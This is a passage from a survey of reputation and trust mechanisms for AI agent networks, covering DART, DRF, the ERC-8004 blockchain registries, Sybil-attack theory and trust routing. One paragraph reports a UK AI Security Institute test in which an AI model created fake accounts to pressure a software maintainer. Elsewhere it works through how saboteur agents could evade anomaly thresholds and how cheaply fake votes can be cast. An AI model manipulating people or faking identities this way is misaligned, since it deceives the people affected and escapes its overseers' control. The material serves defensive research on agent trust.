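Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, combine reputation with a skill profile and current workload. A central orchestrator plans and assigns the tasks, while a blockchain stores the nodes' records. The ratings come from automated tests and from the language model GPT-4o, which marks the quality of each output, so nodes do not vote on one another. The orchestrator scores each candidate as follows:

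score = λ₁ × match + λ₂ × reputation × match − λ₃ × workload

Match measures how closely the node's skill profile fits the task. All the quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 1. Reputation counts only in proportion to match, so a good record in other fields cannot make up for lacking the right skill. The orchestrator then draws the winner at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to e raised to its score.

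Suppose Birch and Cedar, two of the auditors from the earlier example, compete for a job under this rule. Both have a match of 0.9, and each weight is one third. Birch has a reputation of 0.91, and Cedar, who is new, has DART's starting value of 0.50.

| Situation | Birch's score | Cedar's score | Birch's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 0.573 | 0.450 | 53% |
| Birch at half its capacity | 0.406 | 0.450 | 49% |
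| Both idle, Cedar's reputation at zero | 0.573 | 0.300 | 57% |

Birch's long record gives it only a slight advantage, and a moderate workload cancels it. Even if Cedar had the worst possible reputation, it would still win 43% of the time. The formula limits any advantage because two scores can differ by at most 1, which makes the best candidate at most e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to win as the worst. Multiplying every score by ten before the draw would raise Birch's chances in the first and third rows to 77% and 94%, so whoever sets such constants decides how much reputation affects the draw.

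Kumal and colleagues measured what each part of the system adds. They ran 19 nodes through 150 tasks, such as querying databases and operating a computer, and repeated the run five times. Matching tasks to nodes by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.07%. Adding reputation raised this to 90.40%, or two more tasks out of 150, which is less than the typical variation between runs. The full system, which also accounts for workload, pays incentives and detects anomalies, reached 93.33%. That larger gain is harder to attribute to chance, but most of it came from parts other than reputation.

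DART beat all its rivals on only one of four standard programming and mathematics tests, scoring 93.6% on school arithmetic against 93.0% for its closest rival. A rival framework called MegaAgent did much better on both programming tests. The delay the blockchain adds is uncertain, because Kumal and colleagues measured it only on a local test network, where updating a reputation took about five milliseconds.

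Li and colleagues found a similar result for honest nodes. Removing the reputation system from their design lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on general knowledge, 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.8 on programming. The general knowledge test had 153 questions, so the 1.3-point drop was a difference of two questions.

### Nodes that grade one another's work

In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nodes rate one another. A core agent chooses a team of nodes for each task. Every member proposes a solution, then marks the others' solutions out of 100. The software averages each node's marks, giving more weight to raters with better reputations. It raises the node's reputation if the average reaches a threshold and lowers it otherwise.

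The weighting is mild, for the same mathematical reason as in DART. A rater with a reputation of 0.9 counts 2.2 times as much as one with 0.1, so three raters at 0.1 can outvote one at 0.9. A node whose reputation passes 0.9 is also exempt from further reputation checks, which saves effort but would benefit a node that planned to behave well only until then.

Lou and colleagues built pools of 6, 12 and 18 nodes, all running the model DeepSeek-R1. They told 30% of the nodes to act as if they had high ability, 30% low and 40% medium. They mainly compared their method with DyLAN, which also has agents evaluate one another but does not carry reputations over to later tasks.

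| Test | Pool | DRF | DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6 nodes | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| | 12 nodes | 86.5% | 83.1% |
| | 18 nodes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Logic puzzles (BigBench) | 6 nodes | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| | 12 nodes | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| | 18 nodes | 70.5% | 66.2% |

Both methods did better with larger pools. A pool of six contains only about two strong nodes, and each programming task needed a team of three, so even a perfect selector would have to include a weaker node. The comparison suggests that remembering which nodes did well helps when nodes differ in ability. But Lou and colleagues didn't test DRF with its reputations switched off, so some of its advantage may come from other differences between the systems.

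DRF's reported costs were also lower, for example 0.71 compared with 0.81 for DyLAN in the largest programming pool. These figures are the average prices of the chosen nodes, and Lou and colleagues drew each node's price at random between 0 and 1 rather than measuring it. The figures leave out the computing that nodes use to mark one another, which a team of five does 20 times per round.

Two of the printed formulas also contradict the text, perhaps because of misprints. Under one, a node that falls below the threshold loses less reputation for a very bad answer than for a mediocre one, and under the other, a higher price makes a node more likely to win. Anyone reusing the method would have to find out what the software did.

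### When some nodes are hostile

Reputation matters much more when some nodes are malicious. Li and colleagues instructed some nodes to lie and measured accuracy on the general knowledge test.

| Lying nodes | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 of 10 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

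With one liar, the honest majority could mostly correct the damage without help. Once the liars outnumbered the honest nodes, the reputation system accounted for about 50 of the 83 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tested a rival design with a central controller. When they made the controller lie, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.7%, which is a good argument against relying on a single controller that nobody checks.

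Kumal and colleagues added three saboteurs to DART's 19 nodes. The saboteurs behaved well for the first 29 rounds and then began to spoil their outputs, one of them every time and the others 70% and 60% of the time. Over the first 50 rounds, the saboteurs made up 13.6% of the nodes and received 12.4% of the tasks, so the allocation rule gave them about as much work as random assignment would have.

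A separate rule stopped the saboteurs. DART checks every output, gives each job an anomaly score, and permanently removes a node if its average score over its last five jobs reaches 0.65. This caught the saboteurs after 2, 11 and 20 rounds and removed no honest nodes. The success rate was 87.6% during the attack and 99.8% afterwards.

A patient attacker could evade the removal rule. With the weights in the experiment, a completely spoiled job scores about 0.8 if the node has the right skills and meets its deadline. Once a node has five jobs on record, it is therefore removed only if it spoils four of the last five, so a saboteur that ruined every second job would never reach the threshold. Its reputation would fall, but under DART's allocation rule it would lose little work. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the threshold. However, a stricter threshold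 of 0.35 led to false removals at a rate of 13.2%.

DRF's results provide little evidence about how it handles attacks. Lou and colleagues describe their low-ability nodes as possibly malicious, but those nodes only gave poor answers. Every node followed the same instruction to evaluate other nodes' work strictly, so none gave deliberately false evaluations.

### How far the results carry over

In each of these experiments, one research team wrote the instructions and ran all the nodes, so there were no separate owners with customers to win or trade secrets to protect. Many of the nodes were also copies of one model with different prompts. Choosing carefully among near-identical nodes makes little difference, which may be why reputation adds so little in the tests without attackers.

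Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, estimated how much a router could gain from agents that differ. They took published results for 14 agents, built from several models and several kinds of agent software, on 168 tasks in apps such as Spotify and Venmo. Always using the best agent overall would have solved 48.8% of the tasks, using the best agent for each app 54.2%, and using the best agent for each task 79.8%.

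Xia and Wang picked the best agents after seeing the results, so a real router would do somewhat worse. The last figure also includes some luck, because with 14 attempts at a task, one may succeed by chance. Even so, choosing agents by their record on each app achieves only about a sixth of the possible improvement over using a single overall score. On a harder set of 380 tasks, scored with graded marks, it gained one point out of a possible 25. Past performance is a rough guide to who will succeed at the next task, even when the record is honest and specific.

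The effect of reputation is also hard to separate from the effect of extra computation. In Li and colleagues' system, a watchdog uses the language model to check each output it receives. A system that checked every answer and discarded the bad ones might resist liars almost as well without tracking which agents sent them, but they did not test that alternative. They also did not test their system without witnesses' reports, so the results don't show whether those reports helped. The team in DRF uses additional model calls for marking, and CERN's nodes use them for revision. A fairer comparison would give the rival methods the same number of calls.

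Software could check the answers to most of the tasks, such as exam questions with a key or programs with tests. The medical conversations are the main exception. An audit has no answer key, and the payments company rated Birch 95 without knowing whether the report had missed a flaw. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes that a reputation should reflect whether it rests on a superficial automated check or a rigorous expert review. The company's 95 would then count as weak evidence. This would make scores less misleading, but the expert reviews would still be missing.

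### The newcomer's problem

Cedar can't build a track record if every buyer requires one. A router that always picks the highest score likewise keeps newcomers from building one, so the nodes that scored well early keep getting tasks even if better nodes are available.

Suppose two new nodes both start with a beta score of 0.50. One would succeed at 70% of its jobs and the other at 95%. The weaker node gets the first job by chance and completes it, which raises its score to 0.67. It then gets the second job too, and keeps getting work unless its failures come to outnumber its successes. There is an 82% chance that they never do, in which case the better node never gets a job.

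The remedy is exploration, which means assigning some tasks in order to learn about a node instead of to get the best expected result. Lou and colleagues use a standard method for this, the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each node's selection score:

bonus = √(2 × ln(total selections so far) / number of times this node was selected)

After 100 selections, a node chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and a node chosen twice gets 2.15. If their reputations are 0.9 and 0.5 and price is ignored, they score 1.33 and 2.65, so the less familiar node gets the job. Its bonus shrinks each time it is chosen, but if its reputation stayed at 0.5, it would receive about twelve more jobs before the router chose the established node again. That is reasonable for short programming exercises, but few clients would want an unproven firm to do a dozen security audits.

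DART explores through its random draw, which gave Cedar 47% of the jobs when both nodes were idle. DART never stops exploring, so it also keeps giving jobs to nodes that have already proved bad.

Li and colleagues' software estimates the chance that a node will misbehave and excludes it only if the estimate reaches 0.7. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so it is eligible. With their settings, one bad output raises the estimate to 0.68 and a second raises it to 0.77, which excludes the node. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable while these early estimates form, and suggest carrying ratings over from earlier sessions. In an open federation, an excluded operator could also return under a new name and produce two more bad outputs before being excluded again.

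A router can also borrow evidence from related skills. If a node has handled payments well, for example, the router might rate it highly for splitting bills. In simulations by Xia and Wang with specialised nodes and only one result per skill, borrowing cut the loss from poor routing by about 40%. But it also lets a node build a record on easy jobs and use it to win harder ones. The only effective defence they found was to refuse to borrow for any node with no direct experience of the skill, which excludes the newcomers that borrowing was supposed to help.

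Exploration is also harder when the nodes have separate owners. A company that runs all the nodes bears the loss from a failed trial and benefits from what it learns. In a federation with shared scores, the first client to try Cedar takes the risk and every later client can use the result, so each client has a reason to let another go first. A marketplace could pay newcomers to do trial jobs with known answers, like the practice phase in DEALS, but somebody would have to fund the trials and write new ones before the answers leaked.

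## How easily can reputation votes be faked?

In ERC-8004, the largest public rating system for AI agents, a single false vote costs the voter between a quarter of a cent and six cents and can lift the typical rated agent's average above 90 out of 100. The system is a set of registries that opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Its records are public, so researchers can count the votes and trace the money behind the voters, which outsiders can't do in a private marketplace.

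### What the registries store

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. People and agents use the ledger through wallets, which are accounts each controlled by a secret key. Anyone can create any number of wallets without giving a name, but each entry in the ledger costs a small fee.

ERC-8004 has three registries, each with its own smart contract. The Identity Registry issues a numbered non-fungible token (NFT) for each agent, a digital certificate whose holder owns the agent. The token points to a registration file that lists the agent's name and services, much as an A2A agent card does. The registry doesn't test whether there is an AI agent at the address in the file, so a critic in *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, called it a registry of service endpoints.

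The Reputation Registry stores each vote as a number, up to two free-text tags such as "uptime" or "quality", and an optional link to a file with more detail. A voter can revoke a vote, but it stays visible and is marked as revoked. The contract's only rule about who may vote is that an agent's owner, and any wallet the owner has authorised to manage the agent, cannot rate it. But the contract can only compare wallet addresses, so an owner can create a second wallet, send it a few cents for fees and vote from there.

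The Validation Registry is for checking agents' work. For example, a checker might repeat a job and lose a deposit if its report is false. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of this registry on the three chains during their study, so buyers who relied on ERC-8004 had only the votes to judge agents by.

An earlier draft of the standard on Ethereum's website required scores to be between 0 and 100, and an agent had to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. According to the draft, the authorisation "only partially mitigates spam", because an owner can authorise fake clients as easily as real ones. Agents could also have refused to authorise clients who seemed likely to complain. One contributor to the discussion thread proposed dropping the authorisation because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. The deployed contract accepts votes from clients the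 agent has not authorised, and scores can be anything up to 10³⁸, positive or negative.

### Buying a record

An operator can also get an unearned reputation without faking any votes, by buying another agent's identity token. The token is transferable, and the ratings stay attached to it. If Birch sold its token to Cedar's operator, that operator would also get the three hundred votes for audits Birch had done.

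*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets, distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity. The token and the wallet that controls it establish the protocol identity, but ERC-8004 provides nothing on the blockchain to establish the economic identity. The ledger can therefore identify agent 2065 over time, but it can't show whether the same firm or model still does the work.

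*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models the sale of reputations by firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see when a name changes owners, there is always an active market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good ones, so a good name becomes weaker evidence of good work.

Unlike in the model, the ERC-8004 ledger publishes every transfer of a token, and the contract clears the agent's registered payment address when the token moves. A careful buyer could use this record to ignore all votes from before the last transfer. But a seller can hand over the wallet's secret key, or sell the company that holds it, and the ledger will show no transfer. An owner can also keep the token and replace the AI model behind it. Visible transfers can be innocent. Xiong and colleagues found one account, which they associate with a platform called Nookplot,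 that had received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. This looks like a platform registering agents for its users.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files these records link to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
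| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the agents in the second row as having a live service, but the main text counts services that a file declares, so the share that would answer a request may be even lower. Having a rating doesn't mean that an agent offers a service either. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no registration file, so nobody could have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

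Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score to be a useful guide to whom to trust, and found that the registry meets none of them.

*The votes must measure the same thing on the same scale.* The contract's summary function returns a plain mean of whichever votes the caller selects, but voters use a vote's number to record different things. Votes tagged "revenues" on Base averaged about 1,640, apparently in dollars. All 957 votes tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, and all 2,946 tagged "trade" were 0. An agent with a quality rating of 95 and a 1 for "reachable", meaning yes, would have a mean of 48.

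Selecting a single tag doesn't always help. The 19 votes with the tag "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher, probably because some voters scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

Scores from different blockchains also disagree. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.05). If both scores measured the quality of an agent's work, they should tend to rise and fall together. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link records across chains, points out that an agent on five chains has five unrelated identities and five separate reputations. Only the operator's own statement connects them, so an operator with a bad score on one chain can leave that chain out of the statement.

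*A few hostile votes must not control the score.* The contract barely limits a vote's size, so if an agent has n votes with a mean of m, one further vote can move the mean to any target T:

required vote = (n + 1) × T − n × m

The agent with the most votes in the data had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9. A single vote of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero.

A cap on each vote prevents this but leaves a slower attack. Suppose software ignores anything outside the range from 0 to 100. The number of top votes needed to raise the mean is then:

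k = n × (T − m) / (100 − T), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 85 needs 10 votes of 100 to raise its average to 90 (2,700 points over 30 votes), and 40 to raise it to 95. Damaging a rival takes fewer votes. If the rival has 20 ratings that average 95, two zeros lower its average to about 86.

Most agents in the registries have far fewer than 20 ratings. Among votes that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed one top vote to reach 90. Depending on the chain, 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

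Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which extreme values affect much less. An attacker has to supply about half the votes to control a median, which is difficult when each voter is a separate person but not when one person can create any number of wallets. Against the agent with 20 ratings, 21 false votes would be enough and would cost about six cents on Base.

*Each vote must come from a real dealing.* A voter can attach a file that cites a payment or a completed task, but the contract doesn't require or check this, and almost nobody does it. Since a voter may have had a real dealing without citing it, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anybody the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they had cast 5.1% of the votes. A reviewer who used a free service or paid by some other means would also fail this test, so it shows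 that few votes followed an x402 purchase, but not that few followed any dealing.

*Changing a score must cost more than the change is worth.* The median fee for a vote was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The typical agent needs only one vote to pass 90, so these fees are also the typical cost of raising a score above 90. The ten votes in the example above would cost 55 cents on Ethereum and under three cents on Base.

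To estimate what was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. The median agent with any such payment had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a false vote. Past receipts are a rough guide to what a cheat could gain, and these totals leave out payments through shared wallets and escrow accounts. They also show how small the market was. The study found that false votes are cheap, but it did not examine whether they had caused anyone to lose money.

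### Tracing the voters' money

A new wallet can't be used until somebody sends it currency for fees. To find out how many reviewers were acting together, Xiong and colleagues therefore identified the first wallet to fund each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They then removed those reviewers' votes and recalculated the scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
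|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Votes from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such vote | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Strangers can also share a funder. Cryptocurrency exchanges often send customers' withdrawals from a single wallet, so unrelated customers who withdraw money to new wallets would look like one group. A platform that gives new users a few cents for fees would create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. When describing their method, they call the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is about as much as funding records alone can support. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the same reviewers exhibit coordinated Sybil behaviour.

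How much this matters depends on the chain. It probably changes little on BNB Smart Chain, where 20 wallets linked by one funder are unlikely to belong to unrelated customers of an exchange. These wallets cast 21,863 votes, nearly three quarters of the chain's total. On their busiest day they cast 6,295, or one every 14 seconds, and 73% of all their scores were exactly 70.

The figure for Ethereum is the least certain. About 454 flagged reviewers cast roughly 1,265 votes there, an average of fewer than three each, while the others averaged about eleven. The low average might well come from ordinary customers of one exchange, but it might also come from an attacker who uses a new wallet for every few votes.

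There are some signs of manipulation on Ethereum. Among agents that kept at least one vote, removing the flagged votes lowered the median agent's score by 11 points. For agents with a declared service, the ones a buyer might hire, the drop was 15.9 points. In one group, nine wallets with the same funder gave 90 votes to three agents, and 89% of those votes were scores of 100. But honest, satisfied customers would also raise an agent's score, so the drops alone don't prove fraud.

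The study's own payment data on Base give a reason for caution. Reviewers attached a claimed proof of payment to 770 votes, and the funding test flagged 713 of them. But 669 of the 770 cite a reference number that leads to a real payment on the blockchain, so at least 612 flagged votes cite a real payment, although Xiong and colleagues conclude that such claims are worthless because anyone can type anything into the field.

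The voters may have paid themselves, or copied the numbers of other people's payments. They may also have been genuine customers whom the test flagged by mistake. All but one of the 669 payments went into a single marketplace's escrow account, and if that marketplace also funded its users' wallets, genuine customers would all share a funder. These explanations can't be distinguished from the published figures, but recalculating the results without known exchange and marketplace wallets would help.

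The test can also miss real coordination. In one case on Base, an operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a route the main test ignores. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing the contract's transactions back to the operator's wallet and comparing the wallets' behaviour. Traced funding and similar behaviour together are much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone.

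Coordinated votes don't always raise an agent's score. On BNB Smart Chain, removing the flagged votes raised the median affected score by 9.1 points, which is odd if the votes were meant to promote the agents. On Base, the change was close to zero, and many of the votes carry tags such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty". Some of the flagged wallets may belong to automated services that grade agents in bulk. That wouldn't be fraud, but a buyer who treated the wallets as independent customers would still count one service's opinion many times.

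The scores mix incompatible scales, hardly any votes cite a dealing, and a false vote costs a few cents at most. These problems would remain even if the funding test were wrong about every reviewer.

### Can buyers filter out the false votes?

The designers of ERC-8004 expected false votes. According to the draft on Ethereum's website, the protocol's contribution is to publish signals in a common format so that others can build reputation systems on top. The deployed summary function returns an average only after the caller names the reviewers whose votes should count. On this view, false votes in the raw mean are no more a flaw than spam in a search engine's index, because a later step is supposed to deal with them.

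Some companies filter the votes. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains how the company's public directory of agents calculates scores. The directory counts only votes between 0 and 100 with tags from an approved list, and leaves out revoked votes. It gives less weight to votes from wallets with little history and considers how many different wallets have rated an agent. These rules would stop the single vote of −155,000 and some of the crudest floods of fake votes. Because the records are public, the company that runs the directory also cannot secretly delete a complaint, as a private marketplace could from its own database.

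But an attacker can give a wallet a history. In the Base case, 56 of the 80 wallets had each made exactly eight transactions, for whatever purpose, before they voted. An attacker can also wait six months before using a wallet, at no expense.

A list of approved reviewers is harder to get around, but somebody has to choose the reviewers, as with EigenTrust's trust roots. The draft assumed that reputation systems for reviewers would emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

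Filtering by reviewer also reduces reviewers' privacy, because it works only if buyers can recognise them. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal for private credentials, notes that anyone can list all of a client's votes on a given agent and use them to infer things such as trading patterns. A firm that doesn't want competitors to know which auditor it hires therefore has a good reason not to vote, even though its opinion may be one of the few useful ones.

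If the flags on Base are broadly right, a perfect filter would leave 86.8% of rated agents with no score, because nobody has cast an honest vote on them. A buyer would then know as little about those agents as about Cedar.

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the registry, including requiring each vote to cite a payment that the contract can check. This would stop people from flooding the registry with free votes, but an owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, minus fees. Giving more weight to votes backed by larger purchases has the same weakness, although the owner would need more cash for a short time.

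Another recommendation is to limit the combined influence of wallets with a common funder. If exchanges cause the false matches described above, thousands of honest customers of one exchange might share a single limit, while an attacker who withdrew money from five exchanges would get five separate limits.

Several software developers have proposed deposits instead. Later in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the developer of AgentBond notes that an agent can invent clients and have them praise it. Under AgentBond, an agent locks up its own money before a job, and the client receives it if the agent fails. If the agent and client disagree, a majority of three reviewers decides. False praise then can't protect a bad agent from losing money, provided the reviewers are independent and can judge the work. Deposits also favour operators with capital, so Cedar would need savings as well as skill.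 Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, limit how much buyers can lose to fake identities without trying to identify the false votes.

### Is there a trust network to protect?

Part of the dispute is whether agents use the registries to judge one another at all. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David analysed Ethereum records up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of the agents had no client on record, and only 35 had more than four. Agents rarely rated other agents. OB-David concluded that ERC-8004 worked as a public record of identities and ratings but had not become a network in which agents assess one another. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that similarly found many registrations but little sign of operation behind them.

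A reader of the post objected that agents might record only a fraction of their dealings and ratings on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where fees are high, and pointed out that Base had far more activity. Base has 40 times as many votes as Ethereum, but Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the votes on Base, and two fifths of the agents that received votes there had no registration file. The larger number of votes on Base is therefore weak evidence of more trust.

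It is also hard to tell whether a person or an agent cast a vote, because software can hold a wallet's key as easily as a person can. Most votes came from ordinary wallets, which OB-David took as a sign that people were mainly responsible. But the earlier draft only recommended that agents vote from their registered wallet, so an agent that used a different one would look like an unrelated person. The ledger isn't enough to establish whether agents have begun to trust one another, since private dealings may have left no record. It does show that a buyer who consulted the public scores in the spring of 2026 would usually have found no votes, or votes with nothing to back them up.

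### False accounts outside the blockchain

Fake identities can also be created without blockchains. Reid and colleagues report figures for Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, that work out to about 88 agent accounts per human owner. If every account voted, the average owner would have about 88 votes, so the number of accounts is a very poor guide to the number of independent opinions, whatever owners use their accounts for. A site could count owners instead of agents, but it would need a reliable way to identify the owners.

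An AI agent could fake reputation votes without any instruction from its owner. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a July test in which a model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The test did not involve a reputation registry, but an agent that could create and fund wallets could cast false votes in much the same way, and the ledger would record only that some new wallets had voted.

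## Can trust routing limit the harm that fake identities do?

Trust routing can limit how much money fake identities take at any one time, without anyone having to identify them. The method treats trust as a fixed amount that payments use up, so an attacker with 10,000 nodes can take no more than an attacker with four. The limit covers only payments, and it depends on a few nodes that the designers assume to be honest. Three older results explain why designers settle for limiting the damage instead of keeping fake identities out.

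### Why a network can't keep fake identities out

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a node could confirm that two strangers on a network are different parties. The node receives only messages, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. Unless a trusted authority vouches for the strangers, they can prove they are two parties only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute.

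Douceur proved that such tests have two limits. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest node to solve, so an attacker with 50 times that node's computing power can pass as 50 nodes. If the tester tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can reuse the same computer and create as many identities as it likes.

Asking accepted nodes to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Vouching can also fail when honest nodes run their tests at different times. With 300 honest nodes, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of three, and so collect 100 names that each have three honest vouchers.

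Without an authority, a network can keep identities distinct only if all nodes have nearly equal resources, all test every identity at the same moment, and accept a newcomer only when more nodes vouch for it than there are dishonest nodes in the network. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. AI agents are unlikely to meet them either, since one operator may use a laptop and another may rent a data centre.

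Organisations other than official registrars can act as the authority. Douceur points out that systems that identify nodes by internet address rely on the bodies that allocate addresses, whether or not the designers realise it. A marketplace that checks company registrations would also be an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that, in practice, ensuring each party gets only one identity requires a manual or in-person check, and that the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

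### What newcomers pay when names are free

A cheat can also use a free new name to come back with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share, α, of the players. Everyone can see an accurate record of what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

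If names were permanent, players could be honest in every round, because others would punish a cheat in the next one. The average payoff would be 1 per round. With free names, a large population and occasional mistakes, Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable pattern of behaviour can do noticeably better than:

average payoff = 1 − α / (2 − α)

The proof covers values of α below 0.3. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the best average payoff is 0.947. The overall loss is small, but newcomers bear it. In the arrangement that achieves this average, established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and newcomers accept this to become established.

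The proof rests on the fact that a player who cheats gains an extra 1 and can return in the following round as a newcomer. Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established players by enough to cancel that gain. The least wasteful way to create the gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because part of each newcomer's loss is then somebody else's gain. In a large population, the seemingly fairer rule of punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would punish them almost all the time, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

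In real markets, newcomers might pay these dues by charging lower prices or by delivering before they are paid. As long as names are free, a market that treats newcomers no worse than established firms also rewards cheats who change their names, so bad router design is only part of the reason Cedar has trouble getting a first job. The problem is worse than in the model for a registry like ERC-8004, where a returning cheat can buy a good record for a few cents and skip the dues.

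An entry fee can replace the bad treatment of newcomers, but one fee rarely suits everyone. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a given sum matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee has to be about 100 to stop a rich player from cheating once and paying to return under a new identity. A poor player who expects ten honest rounds would gain only 10 from them, and so doesn't join.

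Friedman and Resnick proposed permanent pseudonyms. An authority checks that an applicant has not had a pseudonym before, then signs the new one in encrypted form without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Each applicant gets only one pseudonym, and the authority can't tell which one it is, but the network still needs an authority that can recognise each applicant.

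### Why a neutral formula can be gamed

A node can also use fake identities to raise its standing without any votes from outside its own group. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric scoring formula is Sybilproof, which means that some node can always do better by inventing identities. The only exceptions are useless formulas, such as one that gives every node the same score. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of votes, so that swapping two nodes' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else.

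If a formula is symmetric, meaning that it scores nodes only by their position in the network, an attacker can gain rank by copying the network. In the five-node network from the discussion of EigenTrust, A scored 0.191 and B scored 0.116 when all the nodes shared the root equally. Suppose B's owner registers five new nodes and has them reproduce every vote in the original network. One of the new nodes, A2, has the same position in the copy as A has in the original. A symmetric formula must give both the same score, about 0.096, so B's owner now holds a node that ranks level with A. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger result, that no symmetric formula is safe even if the attacker can add only one node.

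A formula can avoid this result by measuring trust from one particular node, but not every such formula is safe. With A as the root, EigenTrust gives D a score of 0.103. If E didn't exist and D gave its trust to A, D would score 0.044, so D can more than double its score by inventing E.

A safer formula, called max-flow, scores each node by how much trust can flow to it from the root along all the available links. Inventing identities doesn't raise an attacker's score, because all of its identities depend on the same links from outside. But an attacker can still improve its rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose the root gives 5 units of trust to V and 3 to W, and V passes 5 on to W. W scores 8 and V scores 5. If V withdraws its trust from W, W drops to 3 and V, still at 5, ranks first.

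Loiseau's slides describe another formula, PathRank, as safe in both respects. It ranks nodes by their single best path from the root. A node can worsen only the paths that run through it, and the nodes further along those paths already rank below it. But PathRank ignores all other paths, so a node with one good endorsement can rank as high as a node with fifty.

### Trust as a limited amount

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that no reputation system can be generalizable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant at the same time. The design it proposes limits how much an attacker gains from fake identities but doesn't try to prevent them.

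A payment network shows how trust routing can limit the harm from fake identities. Suppose each link has a capacity, the most that one node will risk on another, and honest nodes have extended two links of capacity 10 to nodes that an attacker controls. Honest nodes can then lose at most 20 at once, because any payment from them to the attacker must cross one of those links. Even 10,000 fake identities joined by links of capacity 1,000 would not raise this limit, because they add no capacity to the two links from honest nodes.

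An ordinary rating does not limit the total loss in this way. If buyers will pay up to 20 to any node with a high score, 10,000 fake nodes with high scores put 200,000 at risk.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents in AgentValve, a payment system they proposed in October 2026. It adapts Bazaar, an earlier design for online marketplaces. When AgentValve starts, a few trust roots extend links of limited capacity to other nodes. To pay a stranger, a node needs a route of links to the stranger with enough free capacity at every step. It can also split the payment across several routes. Software outside the blockchain looks for the routes, because searching the whole network on a blockchain would be expensive. A smart contract then checks them.

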